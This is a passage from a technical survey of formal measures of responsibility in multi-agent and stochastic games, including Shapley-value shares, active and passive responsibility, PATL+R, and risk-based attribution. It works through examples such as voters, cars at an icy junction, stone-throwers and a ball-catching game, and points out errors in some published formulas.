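The degree of responsibility depends on how many changes are needed, not on how large or likely they are. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both support the winner. If the first voter is allowed to split the votes, the second has degree 1/2, because a 500–500 split would make the single vote decisive. If the rules forbid splitting, the single vote can never matter and the second voter's degree is 0. Whether someone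 is responsible can therefore depend on an option that nobody considered using.

### Causal backward responsibility

Baier and colleagues define causal backward responsibility for a play of a game that ended in the event $E$, given the strategy profile the agents were following. A coalition is responsible in this sense if it had another strategy that would have avoided $E$, with everyone else's strategies and the results of the chance moves on that play held fixed, and no smaller coalition within it had such a strategy. The agents need not have known any of this. Individual shares of responsibility again come from the Shapley value.

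Baier and colleagues prove that if one translates a causal model into a game with one player per variable, the causally responsible coalitions are exactly the but-for causes. Because the test applies to coalitions, it handles the case of the two fires, where the ordinary but-for test fails. If two people lit the fires, neither could have saved the house alone, but they could have saved it together, so each gets a responsibility of 1/2.

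In the 7–4 vote, any two of the winning voters could have reversed the result by switching. The seven are in identical positions and their shares of responsibility must sum to 1, so each gets 1/7. Baier and colleagues print 1/4, which can't be right, since the seven shares would add up to 7/4.

| Result | Degree of each winning voter | Causal share of each winning voter | Strategic share of every voter |
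|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 1/7 | 1/11 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 | 1/11 |

Each winning voter's causal share is almost the same in a 6–5 vote as in a 7–4 vote, although in the 6–5 vote each of them could have changed the result alone. The degree of responsibility does reflect this difference. But the winning voters' degrees add up to 6 in the first vote and 3.5 in the second, so they can't be used directly to divide a fixed sum such as compensation.

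A coalition that is strategically responsible always contains one that is causally responsible. A plan that would have avoided the outcome whatever the others did would also have avoided it given what they were actually going to do. The converse does not hold, as the three-player coin game shows. When player 1 chose mode B and player 3 failed to match Nature's toss, player 3 bore all the strategic responsibility. But if players 2 and 3 would both have picked heads in mode A, player 1 could also have avoided the mismatch by choosing mode A, so players 1 and 3 each bear half the causal responsibility.

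Another difficulty is that responsibility can depend on where we put the chance moves in the game tree. The definition holds fixed only the chance moves that occurred on the play, and the alternative strategy has to work however any others might have turned out. Suppose that at the icy junction car 1 kept going, car 2 braked and slid, and they crashed. We could draw the tree so that Nature decides whether car 1 slides only after it brakes. That chance move never occurred, so braking would not have been certain to avoid the crash, and nobody is responsible. We could also draw the tree so that Nature decides how well each car's tyres will grip before the cars choose. If Nature gave car 1 good grip, car 1 bears all the responsibility. The two trees give every outcome the same probability, so we could not use crash statistics to choose between them.

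### Marksmen and bystanders

Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Exactly one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. They could have been sure of sparing the prisoner only if all ten had held their fire, since anyone who fired might have had the live bullet. Each therefore has a strategic share of 1/10. The causal share of the marksman with the live bullet is 1, whatever the other nine do. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, likewise gives him a degree of 1 and the others 0, and notes that such calculations assume that everything relevant is known. Both measures correctly identify whose bullet killed the prisoner, but they are arbitrary as judgments of the men, since all ten made the same choice with the same information.

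The case of the four bystanders and three accident victims favours the causal view. When bystanders 1 and 3 helped, the strategic definition gave bystander 3 as large a share of responsibility as bystander 2, who didn't help. Suppose bystanders 2 and 4 would have refused whatever the others did. Either of them could have saved the last victim by helping, so the causal definition gives them 1/2 each and the two helpers nothing.

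Baier and colleagues calculate causal shares for a play in which only bystander 1 helps. If the other three would have refused in any case, any two of them could have saved the remaining victims, so each of the three gets a share of 1/3. Now suppose that bystander 4 would have helped if bystander 3 had. Then bystander 3 could have saved everyone by helping, and bystanders 2 and 4 could have done so by both helping. The Shapley value gives bystander 3 a share of 2/3 and bystanders 2 and 4 shares of 1/6 each.

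Everyone behaves the same way in both versions. The shares differ only because of what bystander 4 would have done in a situation that never arose, so an investigator could not calculate the shares from even a perfect record of events.

### The dispute over the stone-throwers

Baier and colleagues hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible for the broken bottle. Neither could have saved it alone, but together they could have, so each gets 1/2. Chockler and Halpern also give Suzy 1/2, because one change, Billy not throwing, would have made her throw decisive, but they give Billy 0.

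The case for singling out Suzy is that her stone broke the bottle and Billy's never touched it. Wright relies on the same idea in discussing the fire that arrives too late.

Baier and colleagues object that the theory reaches this verdict by relying on a scenario in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and his stone still misses. They want to compare what agents did only with other things that agents could have done, and missing is not one of Billy's actions. Chockler and Halpern themselves note that such a miss contradicts the assumption of perfect aim. Their version of the definition can show that Suzy is a cause without the miss, using a scenario in which Billy doesn't throw, but it still needs the miss to show that Billy is not a cause.

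Baier and colleagues also appeal to the intuition that if two assassins shoot someone at the same moment, each unaware of the other, we would hold both responsible even if one bullet arrived first. The example is persuasive, but perhaps because both assassins intended to kill, and the theory deliberately leaves out intent. A court can convict the slower assassin of attempted murder without finding that he caused the death.

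The paper's own definition, causal backward responsibility, has trouble with a small variation of the example. Suppose Billy throws only if the bottle is still intact after Suzy's turn. Suzy breaks it, so he never throws. If she had held back, he would have thrown, so she could not have saved the bottle alone. Causal backward responsibility therefore gives each of them 1/2, though Billy only watched. Halpern and Pearl's test gives the better answer here. It holds fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw and finds that Suzy alone was the cause, this time without having to assume an impossible miss.

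### Causes in games with simultaneous moves

Several researchers have tried to connect causal models with games. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) translates a causal model into a concurrent game structure, which is like a concurrent stochastic game but without chance. Each variable that represents a decision becomes an agent, and its possible values become the agent's actions. An agent moves after the agents whose variables its own variable depends on, and agents at the same level of this ordering move simultaneously.

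In their example, a human driver and a driving assistant jointly control a car, and a detector alerts the assistant to obstacles. There is an obstacle ahead and the driver is distracted, but the detector sends its signal, the assistant brakes and there is no collision. Without the signal, the assistant would not have braked and the car would have crashed, so the signal is a but-for cause of the safe outcome. In the game, this means that the detector had a strategy that would have led to a collision, provided the others followed their equations.

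Kerkhove and colleagues state that this correspondence holds for any group of agents, but strictly the group must also be minimal, a condition their theorem omits. The detector and the driver together also had a strategy that would have led to a collision, but the detector could have caused one alone, so the pair isn't a but-for cause.

The translation is less useful for Halpern and Pearl's wider notion of cause, because one has to know in advance which facts to hold fixed. One theorem avoids this problem by expanding the group to include the agents whose actions are held fixed. That doesn't help in Suzy's case, because the fact to hold fixed, that Billy's stone didn't hit, is not an agent's action. The translation also doesn't handle probabilities, which Kerkhove and colleagues leave to future work.

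Karimian's master's thesis, *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution* (2025), defines causes directly in games with simultaneous moves. The method starts from the step at which the outcome occurred and looks for the smallest sets of moves in that step that would still have produced it if every other move were replaced with a "wait" that has no effect. It then looks in the same way for the earlier moves that made those moves possible or effective. This gives one or more causal chains, each of which would have been enough to produce the outcome.

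In Karimian's version of the stone-throwing example, Suzy has small stones and needs two hits to break the bottle, while Billy has a large stone and needs only one hit. Suzy has already hit the bottle once when both throw in the same step and it breaks. One chain contains only her moves and another contains only his, so each of them is causally responsible. If Suzy's second stone breaks the bottle one step before Billy throws, he is not a cause. These results match those of Baier and colleagues when the throws are simultaneous and those of Halpern and Pearl when one comes too late, and they don't require supposing that a perfect throw misses.

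Karimian also combines causal and strategic tests. In one example, two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink, and an innocent waiter serves it. If the waiter hadn't served it, one of the killers would have. A guard could have intervened but did nothing. The strategic test used here is whether a group could have avoided the outcome, given what the others were going to do.

| Group | Causally responsible | Strategically responsible | Both |
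|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

Requiring both kinds of responsibility picks out the killers, which seems right. But the labels can mislead, because Karimian's strategic test is essentially the one that Baier and colleagues call causal. The killers and the guard could each have prevented the attempt alone, so under Baier and colleagues' definition each would get a causal share of 1/3 and the waiter would get nothing. Karimian, by contrast, finds the waiter causally responsible and the guard not.

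The disagreement about the guard is about whether doing nothing can be a cause. Karimian says it can't, which would also clear every bystander who refused to help the accident victims. Baier and colleagues treat refusing as a choice like any other. Karimian doesn't divide responsibility among the members of a group, and the games in the thesis involve no chance.

### When agents react to one another

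Holding other agents' actions fixed gave the right answer when Billy stood by, but it can mislead when agents react to one another. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin who wants the bodyguard to look important adds poison only because he has seen the antidote go in. The person survives. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival because, with the poisoning held fixed, the person would have died without it. But the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote, so the person would have survived anyway.

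Baier and colleagues stress that, on their account, neither man is causally responsible for the survival. This is true of each man alone, but together they could have caused the death by leaving out the antidote and adding the poison, so the Shapley value still gives each of them 1/2.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, propose a definition that takes such reactions into account. The decision processes in the title are models in which several agents act at once, chance affects what follows, and each agent may see only part of the state. An agent's information state contains whatever it bases its choice on. Two examples motivate the new definition:

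- An assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water, and his policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it the first time and leaves it alone the second, and the victim dies. To save the victim we have to change the first action and also stop him from using the second opportunity. The but-for test therefore makes his *not* poisoning the water the second time part of the cause of death.
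- A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice of the water is a cause of death, because an antidote in the wine would have neutralised the poison there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water.

Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a minimal set of actions whose change would have avoided the outcome, and divide it into the cause and its contingencies. An action is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information when acting in the altered course of events. If the information would have been different, the action is only a contingency, a background condition of the test. The first assassin's poisoning of the water is the whole cause, and his second decision is a contingency. In the other example, only the poisoning of the wine is a cause. The bodyguard's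 action is not included because changing the assassin's action alone would have avoided the outcome.

The definition doesn't resolve the friendly assassin case, however, because it still counts the antidote as a cause of survival, with the poisoning as a contingency. Avoiding this would require a rule that excludes abnormal situations, such as the friend poisoning unprotected coffee. Triantafyllou and colleagues say their definition can be extended in this way.

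Triantafyllou and colleagues also change how the degree of responsibility is calculated. When Chockler and Halpern's formula is applied to agents, an agent's own contingencies reduce its degree. The assassin with two opportunities would have degree 1 if he had planned to poison the water only once, but 1/2 if he was ready to try again, so being more determined to kill would halve his responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude an agent's own contingencies, which gives him degree 1 in both cases. They then take a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, instead of using only the cause that gives the agent the highest degree, and leave the choice of weights open.

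To see how much the definitions differ in practice, they simulated a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes by playing cards simultaneously. In 250 games that one team failed to win, they searched for changes to its players' actions that would have won the game. Even a five-round game that ended 0–0 had 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative and a contingency. Responsibility shifted from one player to the other as the definitions took more of this information into account.

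The team took 12 actions in each six-round game. In at least half of these games, Halpern and Pearl's definition included two or more actions in causes even though the player would have had different information in the altered game, and the but-for definition included three or more. Correcting for such differences changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change in any game was between 50 and 112 percent, depending on the method. These changes measure departures from principles that Triantafyllou and colleagues themselves proposed, so they show that the choice of definition matters but don't establish which definition is right.

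Chance raises the same problem here as it did with the two game trees. To replay a game with one action changed, Triantafyllou and colleagues treat each random result as a fixed function of the situation and some hidden noise, and keep the noise the same. But different functions can fit the same probabilities. At the junction, the probability of a crash is 0.6 if only car 2 brakes and 0.12 if both do. Suppose only car 2 braked and the cars crashed. The probability that they would still have crashed if car 1 had braked too can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, depending on which function is used.

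Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a class of models that excludes strange possibilities, such as cars that passed safely but would have crashed if car 1 had braked as well. Under this assumption, the answer at the junction is 0.2. The assumption is reasonable for icy roads, but observing more crashes would not confirm it.

The method also assumes that the investigator knows the agents' policies and the noise. It finds causes by exhaustive search, which quickly becomes impractical as games get longer. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples the possible changes and concentrates on the promising ones.

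## Active and passive responsibility in stochastic games

Saying that an agent caused an outcome can mean that its actions were enough to bring the outcome about, or that the outcome would not have happened if the agent had acted differently. Sometimes only one of these is true. For example, if two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have burned down alone, each fire was enough but neither was necessary. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) defines a separate kind of responsibility for each meaning. Later researchers tried to turn these yes-or-no definitions into degrees of responsibility for stochastic games, but the resulting numbers often don't match the original definitions.

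### Ensuring an outcome and failing to avoid it

Parker and colleagues study agents that act simultaneously, each following a fixed sequence of actions called a plan. Nothing is random, so the starting state and the plans determine everything that happens.

- An agent is actively responsible if its own plan ensured the outcome, whatever plans the others followed, and some joint plan would have avoided it.
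- An agent is passively responsible if it had another plan that would have avoided the outcome, with the others' plans held fixed.

The last condition in the definition of active responsibility ensures that nobody is responsible for inevitable events such as the sunrise.

Passive responsibility is the but-for test applied to an agent's whole plan. Since plans don't react to events, holding the others' plans fixed means holding their actions fixed. An investigator who knows the game's rules and starting state can apply the test using only a record of what everyone did. Such a record was not enough to calculate the causal shares of the accident bystanders. The disadvantage is that the test ignores reactions, so the bodyguard whose antidote prompted a friendly assassin to add poison is passively responsible for the victim's survival.

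No agent passes either test when three agents push a car off a cliff and any two of them would have been enough. No agent ensured the fall alone, and none could have prevented it by stopping. For such cases, Parker and colleagues add contributive responsibility, adapted from Braham and van Hees. An agent is responsible in this sense if some coalition's plans ensured the outcome with the agent's plan but not without it, which is the NESS test applied to plans. Each pusher meets this condition because any two pushers could ensure the fall but one could not.

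| Case | Active | Passive | Contributive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people each light a big enough fire | yes | no | yes |
| Two cars enter a junction together and collide | no | yes | yes |
| A car waits at an empty junction and never crosses | yes | yes | yes |
| Three agents push a car when two would be enough | no | no | yes |

The waiting car is actively responsible for not crossing, although it did nothing. "Active" here means the agent's plan was sufficient for the outcome, so the distinction between active and passive responsibility does not match the legal one between causing a harm and failing to prevent it.

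Contributive responsibility never leaves a responsibility void in this setting. If an avoidable outcome occurred, all the agents' plans together ensured it. Suppose we remove the agents one at a time. The empty group can't ensure an avoidable outcome, so at some point we must remove an agent without whom the remaining plans no longer ensure it, and that agent is contributively responsible. The proof fails in games with chance because even the full group's plans may only make the outcome likely. This is why there was a void at the icy junction when each car braked one time in a hundred.

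### Choosing plans in advance

Parker and colleagues want both active and passive responsibility mainly to help agents choose plans. An agent anticipates responsibility if its plan would make it responsible given some starting state it considers possible and some set of plans for the other agents.

They also define a version of active responsibility that takes knowledge into account. Under this version, an agent is responsible only if its plan ensures the outcome from every starting state it considers possible. They prove that an agent always has a plan that avoids this kind of responsibility. If some joint plan avoids the outcome, the agent can follow its own part of that plan, and if none does, nobody is responsible. A designer could therefore verify that a machine will never knowingly make a bad outcome certain. But this requirement is weak, since a car that drives straight into a junction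 satisfies it as long as the other car might wait.

Avoiding passive responsibility is more demanding. If every agent chooses a plan that carries no risk of passive responsibility for missing a shared goal, the group will achieve the goal whenever it is achievable. At a junction with several cars, no driver can guarantee that there will be no collision. But as Parker and colleagues point out, each driver can guarantee not being responsible for one by staying put, and if they all stay put, there is no collision.

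Such plans don't always exist. In the game where two players try to match heads or tails, both risk passive responsibility whatever they pick, so the theorem doesn't help in a case where they badly need to coordinate. Another limitation is that if every car at the junction stays put, none gets across. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) extends the approach to agents with several values, such as safety and reaching a destination.

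Ordinary planning software can check some of these definitions. To test whether an agent is passively responsible for an outcome, one fixes the other agents' actions and uses the software to search for a plan that avoids the outcome. If it finds one, the agent is responsible. This problem is NP-complete. Contributive responsibility is probably harder to check, since the number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) later gave optimal algorithms for attributing and anticipating responsibility.

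The 2023 model has no probabilities, so it treats a driver who thought a collision barely possible the same as one who thought it almost certain. Parker and colleagues say it would be more intuitive to require that the outcome was reasonably likely from the agent's point of view, but leave this to future work.

### Counting, probability and entropy

Mu and Oren (2024), in *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn the three kinds of responsibility into degrees between 0 and 1. Each degree compares the size of two sets of plays. For an agent $i$, an outcome $\varphi$ and a joint plan $\pi$, the active and passive degrees are

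$$D_{\text{active}} = \frac{Y(\text{plays with } \varphi \text{ in which } i \text{ acts as in } \pi)}{Y(\text{all plays with } \varphi)}$$

$$D_{\text{passive}} = \frac{Y(\text{plays without } \varphi \text{ in which the others act as in } \pi)}{Y(\text{all plays without } \varphi)}$$

where $Y$ measures the size of a set. The active degree is 0 if the outcome was unavoidable, and the passive degree is 0 if the plan does not lead to the outcome.

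The contributive degree of $i$ is an average over all coalitions that include $i$ and whose planned actions are compatible with the outcome $\varphi$. Each coalition's value is the fraction of plays with $\varphi$ in which its members act as in $\pi$, or 0 if the outcome would have been unavoidable once the members other than $i$ acted as planned.

Mu and Oren propose three choices for $Y$:

- the number of plays in the set;
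- the total probability of those plays, given the agents' strategies;
- the entropy of the set, which measures how fast the number of plays grows as they get longer.

If $|L_n|$ is the number of plays of length $n$ in a set $L$, its entropy is

$$H(L) = \limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{\log_2(1+|L_n|)}{n}.$$

For example, if the number of plays doubles with every step, the entropy is 1 bit per step. When all plays are equally likely, counting and probability give the same degrees.

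Mu and Oren explain the need for entropy with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents cooperate or defect in each round. One condition requires the agents to make the same choice in every round, and another requires them to make different choices at least once in every 100 rounds. The first condition is much more restrictive, but if the agents choose at random, the probability of meeting either condition for $t$ rounds tends to 0 as $t$ grows.

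Entropy does distinguish the two conditions. Without restrictions there are four joint actions per round, which gives an entropy of 2. Requiring the agents to make the same choice leaves two joint actions and an entropy of 1, while the other condition excludes so few plays that the entropy stays close to 2. However, entropy does not depend on how likely each action is. Two agents that almost always cooperate would usually make the same choice, but the entropy of the first condition would still be 1.

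The degrees work well in the simplest case. If agent 1 defects and the outcome is "agent 1 defects", agent 1's active degree is 1 under all three measures.

Another of their examples is less convincing. Each agent cooperates with probability 3/4, and the outcome is that agent 2 cooperates by round $t$. Mu and Oren consider plays in which agent 2 first cooperates in round $t$, and suppose that agent 1 defected in that round. Agent 1 defects in half of the possible plays, so its active degree is 1/2 by counting. By probability it is 1/4, which is simply the chance that agent 1 defects. By entropy it is

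$$\frac{\log(1+2^{t-1})}{\log(1+2^{t})},$$

which is 0.63 for $t=1$ and 0.90 for $t=10$, and tends to 1. (Mu and Oren print powers of 3 instead of 2, but the limit is the same.) They consider this increase intuitive because the outcome becomes easier to reach as $t$ grows. But only agent 2 decides whether agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 can neither ensure nor prevent it, so under the yes-or-no definition it has no active responsibility at all.

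In Mu and Oren's example for passive responsibility, each agent cooperates with probability 1/2, and the outcome is that both cooperate by round $t$. If this first happens in round $t$, three other joint actions would have avoided it in that round, and agent 2 cooperates in one of them. Agent 1's passive degree is therefore 1/3 by counting and by probability. Measured by entropy, it rises from 1/2 for $t=1$ to 0.90 for $t=10$. Mu and Oren again find the rise intuitive, because the outcome gets harder to avoid as $t$ grows. But we usually treat difficulty as an excuse, so one could equally expect responsibility to fall.

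The contributive degree has a similar problem. Suppose both agents choose at random and happen to match in each of ten rounds. They followed one of 1,024 ways to match ten times, so each agent's degree is 1/1,024 by counting and by probability. Mu and Oren prefer the entropy measure, under which the degree falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/t$. But both agents' choices were necessary for the match, and both are contributively responsible under the yes-or-no definition, so the degree is tiny only because they could have matched in so many other ways.

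### The logic PATL+R

In their 2025 paper, Mu and colleagues keep the probability versions of the active and passive degrees and add them to PATL, the logic of what coalitions can bring about. The extended logic, PATL+R, has formulas such as

$$\langle A\rangle\,\mathbf{D}_{\le d}[\mathrm{CAR}_{i,\pi}(\psi)] \quad\text{and}\quad \langle A\rangle\,\mathbf{D}_{\le d}[\mathrm{CPR}_{i,\pi}(\psi)].$$

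CAR and CPR stand for causal active and causal passive responsibility. The formulas mean that agent $i$'s degree of active or passive responsibility for $\psi$ under the joint plan $\pi$ is at most $d$ when the coalition $A$ follows its strategies. Another operator bounds expected reward. A designer can use the same language to limit both the probability of a crash and a particular car's responsibility for it.

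To check a formula, the algorithm starts with its innermost parts and works outwards, finding the states in which each part is true. It calculates an active degree as follows:

1. Find every play within the time bound on which $\psi$ happens, and add up their probabilities.
2. Add up the probabilities of only those plays in which agent $i$ acts as in $\pi$.
3. Look for a play that avoids $\psi$. If there is none, the degree is 0. Otherwise, divide the second total by the first.

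For a passive degree, the algorithm uses the plays that avoid $\psi$ and fixes the other agents' actions instead. If the action probabilities are unknowns, each degree is a ratio of two polynomials. Mu and colleagues use these expressions to find equilibria among agents that are penalized for responsibility.

Mu and colleagues show that checking a formula is in PSPACE, even though the number of plays can grow exponentially with the time bound. This means that checking needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponential time. Their printed algorithms collect whole sets of plays, which could take exponential memory, but a program can avoid this by generating one play at a time and keeping running totals. They give the same bound for the logic without the responsibility operators, so adding these operators does not worsen it.

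The algorithm counts an outcome as avoidable if there is at least one play without it, while the formal semantics requires a joint plan under which it never happens. At the icy junction the cars may crash even if both brake, so the semantics gives both cars an active degree of 0 whatever they do. The algorithm finds a play without a crash and calculates a ratio. This difference doesn't appear in the paper's examples, because their only randomness comes from the agents' choices of action.

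### Two agents and a ball

The main example in the same paper is a game in which two agents can each try to catch a ball or skip. They collide if both try. Suppose each agent skips with probability $x$.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| skips | skips | ball dropped | $x^2$ |
| catches | skips | agent 1 has the ball | $x(1-x)$ |
| skips | catches | agent 2 has the ball | $x(1-x)$ |
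| catches | catches | collision | $(1-x)^2$ |

Suppose both skip, and consider the outcome "dropped or caught by agent 2". This happens exactly when agent 1 skips, so its probability is $x^2 + x(1-x) = x$. Agent 1 skips in all of these plays, so its active degree is $x/x = 1$. This is right, since agent 1 ensured the outcome by skipping.

The formula also gives agent 2 an active degree, which Mu and colleagues do not calculate. Agent 2 skips in plays with total probability $x^2$, so its degree is $x^2/x = x$. If the agents skip 90 percent of the time, agent 2's degree is 0.9, even though nothing it did could have affected the outcome.

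Now suppose that both go for the ball and collide. To find agent 1's passive degree, we need the plays without a collision, which have a total probability of

$$x^2 + x(1-x) + x(1-x) = 2x - x^2.$$

Agent 2 goes for the ball, as it actually did, in only one of these three cases, the one in which agent 1 skips. Its probability is $x(1-x)$, so for $x>0$ the degree is

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{2x-x^2} = \frac{1-x}{2-x}.$$

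The published denominator is $x^2 + x(1-x) + (1-x)^2$. It wrongly includes the probability of a collision and leaves out one of the two cases in which a single agent catches the ball. The published formula is correct when $x = 1/2$, but can be far off for other values:

| Probability of skipping | Probability of a collision | Correct passive degree | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
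| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In every row of the table, both agents went for the ball and collided, and either could have avoided the collision by skipping. The correct degree still ranges from 0.09 to 0.47 because it depends on how likely the agents were to take an action that neither of them took.

This dependence becomes stranger if the agents have different habits. Suppose that agent 1 skips 90 percent of the time and agent 2 only 10 percent. If they collide, agent 1's passive degree is $0.81/0.91$, or about 0.89, while agent 2's is $0.01/0.91$, or about 0.01. Agent 2 gets almost no responsibility even though it almost always rushes for the ball. If it never skipped, its degree would be 0 and agent 1's would be 1.

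The reason is that the passive degree is the conditional probability that the *other* agents act as they did, given that the outcome does not happen. When agent 2 nearly always goes for the ball, the agents usually avoid a collision only because agent 1 skips. Agent 2's degree is therefore very small, since it is the chance that agent 1 goes for the ball in a play without a collision.

The active degree is also a conditional probability, but it conditions on the wrong event. It is the probability that the agent acts as it did, given that the outcome happens, whereas active responsibility is about whether the outcome must happen, given what the agent did. A collision requires both agents to go for the ball, so each gets an active degree of 1, although neither ensured the collision alone. The degree can also be too low. If two people each independently light a fire big enough to burn down a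 house with probability 0.1, the house burns down with probability 0.19. Anyone who lights a fire ensures that the house burns down, but has an active degree of only $0.1/0.19$, about 0.53.

Mu and Najib later wrote that this approach does not use counterfactual reasoning or guarantee a fair attribution. Their 2026 definition replaces the ratios with a Shapley value.

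## Responsibility as a share of avoidable risk

The active and passive degrees depend on how often the agents take particular actions, so they don't isolate how much a single agent's strategy adds to a risk. Mu and Najib's 2026 definition is meant to measure this by comparing how likely the outcome is when the agent keeps to its strategy with how likely it would be if the agent joined an effort to prevent it.

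### From certainty to risk

Mu and Najib begin with their NESS test, which is Parker and colleagues' contributive responsibility with strategies in place of plans. Agent $i$ passes the test if there is some coalition $J$ whose strategies do not ensure the outcome alone but do ensure it when $i$'s strategy is added.

To turn this into a number, they define $v(A)$ as the lowest probability of an outcome $\varphi$ that the agents outside a coalition $A$ can achieve while the members of $A$ keep their strategies:

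$$v(A) = \min_{\sigma'_{-A}} P(\varphi \mid \sigma_A, \sigma'_{-A}).$$

$\sigma_A$ stands for the strategies that the members of $A$ follow, and $\sigma'_{-A}$ for any strategies the other agents might adopt instead. If $A$ contains all the agents, no strategies can change, so $v(A)$ is the probability of the outcome under the profile. If $A$ is empty, $v(A)$ is the lowest probability of the outcome that all the agents could achieve together.

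An agent's share of responsibility is its Shapley value in $v$. Shares are never negative, because moving an agent into $A$ leaves one fewer agent trying to prevent the outcome, and so can't lower $v$. By the efficiency axiom, the shares add up to the difference between $v$ for all the agents and $v$ for the empty coalition. Mu and Najib call this difference the attributable value. It is the avoidable part of the risk. (Their further claims, that shares add up across separate outcomes and never fall when the outcome is widened, are less secure.)

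Agent $i$ passes the yes-or-no test if there is a coalition $J$ with $v(J) < 1$ and $v(J \cup \{i\}) = 1$. Any agent who passes therefore has a positive share. An agent can also have a positive share without passing, by raising the risk without making the outcome certain.

### Neither car brakes

At the icy junction, suppose both cars keep going. The values of $v$ for a crash are:

| Cars that keep their strategies | What the others do to prevent a crash | $v$ |
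|---|---|---|
| both | – | 1 |
| car 1 | car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| car 2 | car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| neither | both brake | 0.12 |

If car 1 joins the coalition first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6, and car 2 then raises it from 0.6 to 1. If car 2 joins first, it raises the probability only from 0.12 to 0.2, and car 1 does the rest. The averages are

$$\text{car 1: } \frac{0.48+0.8}{2} = 0.64, \qquad \text{car 2: } \frac{0.08+0.4}{2} = 0.24.$$

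These add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that both cars would have slid even if both had braked. Every order of joining starts from 0.12, so neither car's responsibility includes it.

Both cars kept going, but car 1 has the larger share because its better brakes gave it a bigger chance of avoiding the crash.

People seem to share this intuition to some extent. *Blame the Skilled*, by Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado, which Mu and Najib cite, describes an experiment in which 52 people judged teams of two darts players. A team lost only if both players missed the centre, just as the cars crash only if neither stops. In practice throws, skilled players hit the centre 75 percent of the time and unskilled players 30 percent. When a team lost, participants rated skilled players' blame at an average of 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and unskilled players' at 5.69. Of the 52 participants,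 29 blamed skilled players more, 19 blamed them less and 4 blamed both equally.

However, the experiment is weaker support than it looks, because the darts players were presumably trying to hit the centre. In Mu and Najib's terms, a player who aims and misses is like a car that brakes and slides, so the player's share is 0 regardless of skill.

Participants in the experiment also gave skilled players more blame than unskilled ones, but almost the same credit when teams won (6.13 and 6.05). Mu and Najib's measure lacks this asymmetry because it treats good outcomes exactly like bad ones. Suppose both cars brake, and take "safe passage" as the outcome. The worst that cars outside the coalition can do is now to keep going, so $v$ is 0.88 for both cars, 0.8 for car 1, 0.4 for car 2 and 0 for the empty coalition. The shares are again 0.64 for car 1 and 0.24 for car 2.

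### When the cars sometimes brake

Now let car 1 brake with probability $x_1$ and car 2 with probability $x_2$. Whatever one car does, the other always does best to brake, which gives

$$\begin{aligned}
v(\{1,2\}) &= (1-0.8x_1)(1-0.4x_2), & v(\{1\}) &= 0.6(1-0.8x_1),\\
v(\{2\}) &= 0.2(1-0.4x_2), & v(\varnothing) &= 0.12.
\end{aligned}$$

If car 1 joins first, it adds $0.6(1-0.8x_1) - 0.12 = 0.48(1-x_1)$. If it joins second, it adds $0.8(1-x_1)(1-0.4x_2)$. Averaging these, and doing the same for car 2, we get the shares

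$$\text{car 1: } (1-x_1)(0.64-0.16x_2), \qquad \text{car 2: } (1-x_2)(0.24-0.16x_1).$$

For cars that always or never brake, the results are:

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Probability of crash | Car 1's share | Car 2's share | Responsible under the yes-or-no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | nobody |
| brakes | keeps going | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | nobody |
| keeps going | brakes | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 | nobody |
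| keeps going | keeps going | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | both |

The two definitions disagree in the middle rows. If only car 1 brakes, car 2 has a share of 0.08 because it raised the risk from 0.12 to 0.2. Under the yes-or-no test nobody is responsible, because car 1 might have stopped in time, so the crash was never certain. The disagreement is larger when only car 2 brakes, since car 1 then adds 0.48 to the risk and is still not responsible under the yes-or-no test.

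The shares also change smoothly as the probability of braking changes. When each car brakes one time in a hundred, the yes-or-no test produces a responsibility void, but the shares are about 0.632 and 0.236, barely different from those of cars that never brake. Some agent has a positive share whenever the risk is higher than it needed to be. Nobody has a share if both cars brake and still crash. This is intended, because the shares cover only avoidable risk.

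Some results are harder to accept, because a car that usually brakes can have a larger share than one that never does. Suppose car 1 brakes 80 percent of the time and car 2 never brakes. Car 1's share is $0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.128$, while car 2's is $0.24 - 0.128 = 0.112$. Car 1's share is larger because its brakes are good and each lapse leaves them unused. Its share becomes the smaller one only if it brakes more than five-sixths of the time.

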